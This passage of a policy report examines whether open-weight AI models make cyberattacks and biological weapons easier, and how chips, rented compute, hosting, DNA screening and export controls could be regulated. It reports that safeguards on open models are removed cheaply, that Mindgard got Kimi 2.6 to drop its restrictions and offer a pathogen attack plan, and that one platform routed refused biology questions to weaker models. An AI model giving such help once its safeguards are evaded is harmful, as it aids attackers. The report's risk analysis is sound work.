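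A developer should run this comparison on a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did before it released its open model gpt-oss in 2025. It also has to choose what to compare the model with. If it compares each open model only with the last one, every release may look only slightly more dangerous and pass the test. But if each of ten releases made attackers 5% more effective than the one before, they would end up 63% more effective.

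The effect of releasing an open model also depends on how many developers can build a similar one. If GLM-5.3 was the only open model that could build exploits this well, publishing it made a real difference to the risk of attacks. If three other companies were about to publish something similar, Z.ai could have delayed the danger by only a few weeks by withholding the weights. When there are many such developers, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, but attackers still get the model. If only two or three developers were at that level, one of them could wait six months before publishing, which could allow time to install the patch on a quarter of the company servers in the table.

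## Do open models make biological weapons easier to build?

Publishing a dangerous capability could do more lasting harm in biology than in computer security. Software makers can often repair a flaw before an open model is good enough to exploit it, but nobody can send out an update for the human immune system. However, building a biological weapon takes difficult laboratory work, and a downloaded model can do little more than advise on it, whereas a hacker can carry out a whole attack from a keyboard.

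### From information to an attack

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, says getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway. An attacker still has to obtain materials, then design, build and test a pathogen or toxin, turn it into a weapon and release it. A model could explain published research, suggest designs, help to work out why an experiment failed and organise the project, but it can't supply the materials, equipment or hands-on skill.

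An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an untrained person has a one in ten chance at each of four stages, or one in 10,000 overall. A model that doubles the chance at one stage raises the overall chance to one in 5,000. A model that doubles it at all four raises the overall chance 16 times, to one in 625. A test of a single stage can therefore miss most of a model's effect, and a stage where the model doesn't help still limits the overall chance.

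How well an obstacle works also depends on who is trying to build the weapon. RAND (2026) expects that cutting off materials and information may stop someone working alone with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers and is more likely to be deterred by higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

### What the experiments found

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an event as still to come. With no attack to study, researchers have to rely on exercises and experiments. In RAND's *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk* (2024), experts played attackers and wrote plans with or without a language model. The plans written with a model were not significantly more viable than those written without one. The exercise tested only planning, and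 its models are now very old.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. The team randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions about biology. The judges did not know who had used a model.

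The trial's main outcome was whether participants finished the three central tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval includes effects ranging from a cut in the success rate to about a quarter of its level without models to a 2.6-fold increase. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

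The other results lean towards a small benefit. When growing human cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models got there about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the team estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

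The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial may overstate how much models could help a lone attacker, since the participants got a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy anything suspicious. It may also understate the danger, because it tested novices with four hours of training in using the models, and a trained biologist would spot more of the models' errors. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

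The age of the models matters most. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. A model that gives fewer wrong sequences would reduce one of the participants' main problems, but only another trial could show how much that would help.

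Brent and McKelvey had already argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that the models of the time raised the risk, and they asked for tests of whether a model can guide someone through the key elements of success. The trial gives them some support on one point, because more than half of the novices learned to grow cells from the internet alone, though experts had expected this to be hard without a teacher.

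### What do open weights add?

None of the participants used an open-weight model, but the result applies to such models indirectly. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within the margin of error of GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the trial. The index doesn't measure biology specifically, but since early 2026 anyone has probably been able to download a model that gives roughly the same help, and the open models of late 2026 are stronger.

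Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risk by training the model as a capable attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats, gave gpt-oss access to a web browser, and used reinforcement learning to make it as good at the tasks as possible. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added at most a little to the biological capabilities people could already download.

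This is a sensible way to test an open model because it measures what recipients could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves on release day. But it measures answers to test questions, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. Its conclusion also covers only gpt-oss. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology as a precaution. If open models have caught up with GPT-5 in biology as they have in general, some of them may now reach the High threshold, which gpt-oss did not.

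To find out whether open models make biological weapons easier to build, somebody would have to test each new model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the practices, and most met none.

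Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models for a 2026 study. She says their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The study supports the view that withholding a leading model's weights no longer keeps its information from a capable attacker. It doesn't show how many more people could finish a weapon, and Guerra says the risk is really hard to test from end to end.

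Many users wouldn't have to remove the safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports on 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious refused almost every dangerous biology question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, persuaded Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions, and that the model then offered a detailed plan for an attack with AI-designed pathogens. The offer is alarming, but it doesn't show that the plan would work. The participants in the trial also got confident answers that were wrong.

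### What a closed developer can see

Developers of closed models have become less reassuring about their own products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were clearly well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic can't give the same assurance about its current models. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defines that threshold and decides when a model has crossed it. As a precaution, it restricts a wide range of biology questions on Fable 5, including many with peaceful uses.

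In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can also help vaccine developers, but Anthropic's staff investigated further after noticing that supposedly civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and warned governments and other AI companies.

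The operator returned within days and then changed the platform so that other models with weaker safeguards received the biology questions Claude would refuse.

Two further cases differ in how much Claude helped. In one, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and Anthropic estimates that the two weaker models used instead gave mainly clerical help. In the other, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

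Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its account because it withheld the scientists' names and countries, and it has a commercial interest in showing that closed access is safer.

As with the Chinese spies, Anthropic could detect and ban these users only because their requests passed through its own computers. If the same scientists ran Kimi K3 on their institute's machines, no developer would receive the grant application. But closed access doesn't guarantee monitoring. The platform hid many requests behind a service that stores no customer data.

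If one company's model refuses a determined user's questions, the user will take them to the most permissive model that is good enough to answer. In a market with only three developers, all closed, the companies could warn each other and raise their standards together. But once somebody publishes the weights of a capable model, users have a permissive alternative that none of those companies can withdraw.

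### Biological design models

Some of the software that worries biologists most, including biological design models, comes from outside the large AI companies. These models learn from DNA or protein data instead of text, and can predict how a protein folds or propose new genetic sequences. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) mentions an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, but they show that such models can design a working virus.

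Many of these models, like AlphaFold, cost very little to train. The largest cost more. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners published in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about two thirds as much computation as training V3, which would cost roughly $4 million at V3's price per operation. But its developers released the weights, code and data, so others can use it without paying to train it.

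In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that drug companies mostly keep their tools and data to themselves, and that she is more concerned about open ones, including those from universities. In one survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

Concentration among frontier developers gives a government very little control over protein models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only companies allowed to build frontier language models, a university laboratory could still train a protein model and post it online. Few protein models would come near the compute thresholds in current AI laws.

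Users have generally needed expertise to run such tools properly, but they may soon need less of it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models can carry out the first interactions with biological tools, which could help people who lack the expertise. They recommend further tests of whether agents can also do the design work. Reliance on agents gives the large developers some indirect control, because a closed agent can refuse to operate a dangerous tool. That control lasts only until an open agent can do the same job, and SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks.

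### Can a model be kept ignorant?

A developer can't monitor a model that other people run, but it can try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material by removing documents about it from the training text before training begins. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the organisation gave frontier developers lists of dangerous biological topics for this purpose, and that several models were built using these lists.

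Researchers test a model's safeguards by training it on harmful material and counting the training steps until the dangerous ability returns. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps, while TAR, a method that trains a model to resist this kind of retraining, lasts for hundreds.

Removing the data before training seems to work much better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and they did no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

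Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is the most promising safeguard for open weights, since a user can't switch it off. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment, and a large model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering has been tested more severely in biological design models. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) found that further training on the withheld kinds of data restored some of the missing ability. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that frontier systems may increasingly help users restore capabilities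 that developers filtered out, or find other tools that provide them. If so, filtering would mainly delay misuse and stop people with few skills, which would still be worthwhile if it did little harm to medical research.

### Is attack faster than defence?

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei gave a reason to treat biology differently from other fields. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. So he doubts that giving everyone the same capabilities would help defenders more than attackers.

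The Covid vaccines support his point about speed. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the first vaccine 11 months later, and most of the world waited longer. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI that designs vaccines instantly would have saved only days.

The lag between closed models and open ones helps defenders less in biology than in computer security. A four-month lag gives a well-run company enough time to install most patches, but the fastest Covid vaccine took 11 months, even though scientists knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders who learn only that a new model is dangerous don't know which pathogen to prepare for.

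The weak point in Amodei's argument is its reliance on "widely available materials". About 95% of the novices in the trial failed at the central tasks, even though they had the materials and could consult unfiltered models. Guerra said in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Critics of restrictions on open models similarly say that an attacker also has to get past the companies that synthesise DNA, but those companies are an obstacle only if they check their orders.

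Physical barriers offer less protection when many people try to build a weapon. With the illustrative chance of one in 10,000, a hundred attempts would give about a 1% chance that anyone succeeds. If a model doubled the chance at all four stages, that would rise to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could give each person little help and still increase the danger to the public.

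The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter reply that wide access to models helps defenders keep up with attackers and find and repair weaknesses. Their clearest example is cybersecurity, and the argument about repair applies poorly to biology. The argument about access applies better, because doctors and vaccine researchers can run an open model on confidential data, and people in countries Anthropic doesn't serve can use it lawfully. Most of the 35 research efforts Anthropic found were ordinary science by such people.

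Governments can also prepare before an attack by improving ventilation, stocking masks and setting up early detection of outbreaks. These measures would help against many pathogens, including natural ones, and would make slow vaccine development matter less. Publishing a model doesn't provide any of them. Open models help defence mostly by speeding up research, but the main limits on defence are trials, factories and public spending.

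Amodei accepts that the balance is an open question and wants developers to settle it by testing models before release. Advocates of open weights could agree to that without accepting his forecast, because a developer can't get the weights back after publishing a dangerous model. Holding back a safe model is easier to correct, though a six-month delay could still lead to deaths if researchers would have used the model to speed up a treatment.

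## What can regulators do once developers are many or weights are public?

A government that can't supervise every AI developer can still intervene at other steps that an attack depends on: making the chips, renting them out, publishing the weights, hosting the files and, for a biological weapon, selling the materials. A few companies control some of these steps, while many people could carry out others.

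### Chips

Of AI's main inputs, advanced chips have the most concentrated supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture most leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that this concentration makes chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Officials can also count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and a data centre with tens of thousands is hard to hide.

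Concentration among chip suppliers can therefore partly substitute for concentration among developers. Suppose fifty companies want to train a model that takes 20,000 chips for three months. If only eight of them own or rent that many, a regulator with good sales records can focus on those eight. Sastry and Heim's paper suggests an international register of advanced chips for similar purposes. A register would show who has the chips but not what the chips are used for, so someone would still have to inspect the eight companies.

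Better training methods gradually weaken limits on chips. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a training run that takes 20,000 chips today will take 2,500 in two years, and far more than eight companies will have that many. Distillation weakens the limits too. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their supply of chips would ordinarily allow. Limits on chips can still slow the training of new models, but they do little about a model that is already public, because running it takes very few chips (Moonshot recommends 64 for Kimi K3).

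Buyers also evade the limits. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also sells Chinese companies computing power from chips that stay in Southeast Asian data centres. Until recently, this was a way around the limits without smuggling.

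### Rented computing power

Chip rental is also concentrated, with five providers owning 71% of the world's AI computing power. A provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can cut them off. But it usually can't tell whether they are training a model or running one.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from China, or from certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this limit with about 330 of Nvidia's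 more advanced chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates it with about 750 of the older H100s. Both can be right because the newer chips are more than twice as powerful.

The training of DeepSeek's V3 gives an idea of what the limit allows. It took 2.788 million chip-hours on chips that calculate about as fast as the H100, so a company with 750 H100s could repeat it in about five months. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about six times as many operations as V3, and would each take that company two and a half years. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 13 years. The rule therefore seriously hinders frontier training in rented data centres, but still allows a lot of distillation, retraining and use of finished models.

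A Chinese customer could hide behind an intermediary or a foreign subsidiary. The rule therefore covers indirect access too, and exporters have to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. They also need licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Shipments there to companies based in the United States are exempt if the sellers report them monthly. How well this works will depend on the ownership checks, because an inspector can count the chips in a building in an afternoon but may need months to find out who really owns a customer.

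### Publishing and hosting

Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule about open-weight models has to take effect before release, when a regulator can still ask for test results or order a delay. The usual ways around such a rule are to publish from another country or to leak the files.

Once the weights are public, regulators can still act through hosting sites, which can see which accounts download a model and can delete the copies they host. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that this makes a banned model harder to use than people assume. Most people would get the model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. He compares the result to the market in stolen credit cards,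 which exists but which ordinary companies avoid.

That seems right about ordinary companies and casual users, but a determined attacker could still find a copy elsewhere. Even Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would take only about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection.

### Synthetic DNA

Governments can also make biological weapons harder to build by controlling access to materials, whichever AI model an attacker uses. Companies that synthesise DNA can check whether an order matches part of a dangerous virus or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to order it. The market is moderately concentrated. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has claimed that its members, who promise to screen orders, represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

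An attacker can go to another supplier, split an order among several companies, or buy a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. In a 2023 experiment that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt helped run, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. An AI model may also design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs, and that an update caught most of them.

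Screening was largely voluntary in the United States when those experiments took place. Under federal guidance from 2024, scientists with government research money were supposed to buy only from companies that screen, but private buyers had no such duty. Binding rules for every supplier would cost little compared with supervising fifty AI developers. They would also help against attackers who use no AI, though not against someone who grows a pathogen from a natural sample.

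### What export controls can't recall

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that US export regulations don't cover "published" software and technology.

The Biden administration tried to control weights within that limit. Its January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule excluded published models and any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. Each larger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally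 rescinded it in November 2026.

The US government can restrict access to a closed model through its developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, Khawam writes, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

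It isn't clear that the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that a customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that the department exceeded its authority. But the order took effect at once because Anthropic ran the models. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the order would have changed very little.

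Export controls can limit chips, remote computing and weights that are still private. Applied to open models, they would require developers to check who their users are, which Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. Export controls also do little to stop an attacker who lives in the country that imposes them.

### A rule stops at the border

While Fable 5 was unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The American order had no effect on either company. President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that American AI companies, as well as their foreign customers, would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

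In the earlier example, ten developers each had a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model, which made it 65% likely that at least one would. If three of the ten are in one country and its government stops all three from releasing one, the chance falls only to 52%. A government can closely supervise its few domestic developers and still face most of the danger from developers abroad.

Strict rules at home may also move customers abroad. Just Security published an argument that ending open-weight development in the United States would send users to Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. Many users have already switched. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter, and most of those models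 were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than the average company does, but its figures omit everyone who runs a model on private machines.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this a political problem for Washington. Within days of its announcement on 16 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised possible sanctions on Chinese developers that distil American models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes him warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". Officials were also reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, and Lawfare later described talk of making companies liable for hosting them.

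The industry answered on 24 July with the letter that Microsoft published. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) was still giving an early count of 25 signatories on 5 August. Google and OpenAI had joined over the weekend after publication, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 27 August, about 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic never did, and David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its closed models from competition.

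Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will have more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He also fears misuse, but he thinks a ban that applied to American businesses would not reach the people planning attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

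Despite the accusations, the two sides agreed on several points. Both opposed banning open weights and thought they widen access and give customers more control. Both accepted that nobody can take weights back once they are released. They also proposed similar remedies for distillation. The signatories wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, and Amodei said he wanted the same. But he pressed for a crackdown, while they were more worried about restrictions on distillation as a normal technique.

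The signatories and Amodei disagreed mainly over who benefits when a dangerous capability becomes public. The signatories expected defenders to gain, while Amodei feared that attackers might gain more and wanted each model tested to find out. The signatories also warned that having only a few closed models would create single points of failure. This is one of the letter's stronger points, because the government had switched off two leading models the month before, but Amodei did not answer it.

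The letter also doesn't mention mandatory testing or chip exports. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Testing before release is meant to catch harms that nobody has demonstrated yet, so it's hard to see how both sides could get what they asked for. Nvidia sells chips and helped lead the letter, so the letter was unlikely to call for tighter limits on chip sales.

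### Ban, test or delay?

A ban on businesses using open models is the weakest of the proposals. It would mainly burden law-abiding companies and would barely affect a criminal with a downloaded copy. According to Uren's account of a congressional report, some of those companies would pay up to 30 times as much per token for an American model.

MacCarthy's ban is narrower and more sensible, because it would apply only to models that had failed a safety review. He argues that a review has no force without such a consequence. He wants the United States to require every model sold there, foreign or domestic, to meet its safety standards. This would give Chinese developers a reason to submit to tests, though it would work better on a company that sells subscriptions than on one that posts its weights and earns nothing from American users.

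Mandatory testing of open models isn't worth much unless it differs from testing of closed ones. Evaluators can test a closed model with the filters and account checks that its users will face, but before testing an open model they have to remove its refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy replies to sceptics by pointing out that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but its developer can repair them afterwards, so the two cases are less alike than he suggests.

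Tests also need a pass mark. Amodei would exempt weaker models, including those from start-ups and universities, and have the rest judged on the evidence. But there is no agreement yet on how much extra risk is too much, and if a model helps both hospitals and criminals, a regulator will have to weigh the benefits against the harm.

A delay is easier to justify when defenders can fix the danger. In the earlier illustration about patches, 25% of company servers were still open to attack four months after a closed model appeared, and 3% after seven. Three extra months would have protected most of the remaining servers, but would also have kept a useful model from people without access to the closed one. Three months would achieve much less in biology. A developer that delays alone may also lose its customers without making anyone safer if somebody else publishes a similar model.

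Testing and delay work well together. Regulators could let developers release a model's weights at once if the model adds little to what people can already download, make them wait if the danger is temporary, and keep the weights closed if the model might help to start a pandemic. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also reject a simple choice between open and closed. In the United States, this system would face a constitutional objection. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. People can't read weights as they read source code, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

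### What governments have decided

By December 2026 no major government had banned open weights, and the existing rules treated them very differently.

| Government | Treatment of open-weight models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Less paperwork for openly licensed models, unless they pose systemic risk | In force |
| United States, federal | A voluntary review before release covers closed models only | In use since August; the text is unpublished |
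| California | The same duties for open and closed models above 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| China | A licence to export the weights of the largest or best models, unless already public | Draft; registration of exports is already compulsory |

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free, openly licensed models from some technical documentation, unless the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, all developers have the same duties to test their models and reduce the risks. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a risky model. A developer can do this with a model it runs as a service, but not with weights that other people have already downloaded. The Commission's guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the changes take more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing a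 model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does it doesn't count as a new developer.

The American review follows from an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, says the government may get access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told the companies that only closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities would be reviewed, though an open model might need review later if it represented a breakthrough. Guancha, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese open models are exempt too and calls this a setback for Amodei.

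Oddly, the exemption spares models from review even though their developers can never repair the published copies. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a security test. MacCarthy notes that Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would then need no review.

California makes no such distinction, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not cover the Chinese models that worry US officials. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have passed that level by 20 October.

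The Trump administration has also held back from punishing Chinese developers for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that none had been put on the government's trade blacklist for it by mid-October. Anthropic meanwhile changed its service so that users can't edit a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. In November, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The congressional report that Uren describes recommends building up American open-weight models to give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones.

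The largest change may come from China, whose commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October to add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. A developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have more than 2 trillion weights, according to ChinaTalk. The draft would also ban the export of AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking governments or critical infrastructure. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an app or a paid API.

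The draft has a large exception. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft doesn't cover technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release, and that open-sourced technology might get automatic permission. The draft doesn't settle whether a company needs a licence to publish a new model. If a licence is required, the Chinese government could decide which of China's best models the world may download, but otherwise developers could avoid the rule by publishing. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

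Some Chinese AI companies began restricting their models while the export ban was still a proposal. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. There was already evidence of misuse, as CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it has not chosen to.

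If so, the jurisdiction problem is smaller than it looked in July. Two governments could regulate nearly all leading developers, since most are American or Chinese and few are based elsewhere. But the two governments would have to want the same thing, and China's proposal protects its companies' intellectual property at least as much as it protects anyone from attack.

### Using the months before a capability spreads

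All these measures delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but none is likely to prevent it for good. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that as training gets cheaper, a government that wants to stop the spread has to watch more and more people with ever smaller computers. She proposes that society use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for a world where anyone can have it.

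Open models lag the frontier by about four months on average, and by four to seven months in hacking, so regulators have little time to prepare before a dangerous ability reaches open models. They can start preparing only when somebody outside the company knows what the model can do. A developer that finds a dangerous ability should therefore tell the government at once, including how the model performs without safeguards. If officials got access 30 days before release, as the June order allows, they would have about five months instead of four.

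In cybersecurity, most of the work of finding flaws and installing patches can fit into that time. Somebody also has to find the equipment that won't be patched in time and replace it or take it off the internet. A small hospital can't do that without money and outside staff, so a government that relies on the buffer has to arrange both beforehand.

In biology, four months is enough time to update the software that screens DNA orders and to warn laboratories and suppliers what to look for, but not to pass a screening law, improve the ventilation of public buildings or develop a vaccine. Governments would have to do those things before any particular model gave them a reason to.

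Regulators also have to notice when a buffer ends. The British and American testing institutes already compare the best open models with older closed ones, and they could tell defenders when an open model reaches a level that caused alarm in a closed one. The American exemption for open weights makes this harder, because the American institute may not see a model before its public release. Planners should also expect some buffers to be much shorter than average. For example, defenders will have at most a month if two developers discover the same ability within a month of each other and one of them publishes its model.

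## How do the risks compare between consolidated and competitive markets?

The time defenders have before a dangerous ability spreads depends on how many developers can reproduce it and whether any of them publishes. Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into most company networks by itself. Three developers could eventually build such a model in a consolidated market, compared with 20 in a competitive one.

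### After a month and after a year

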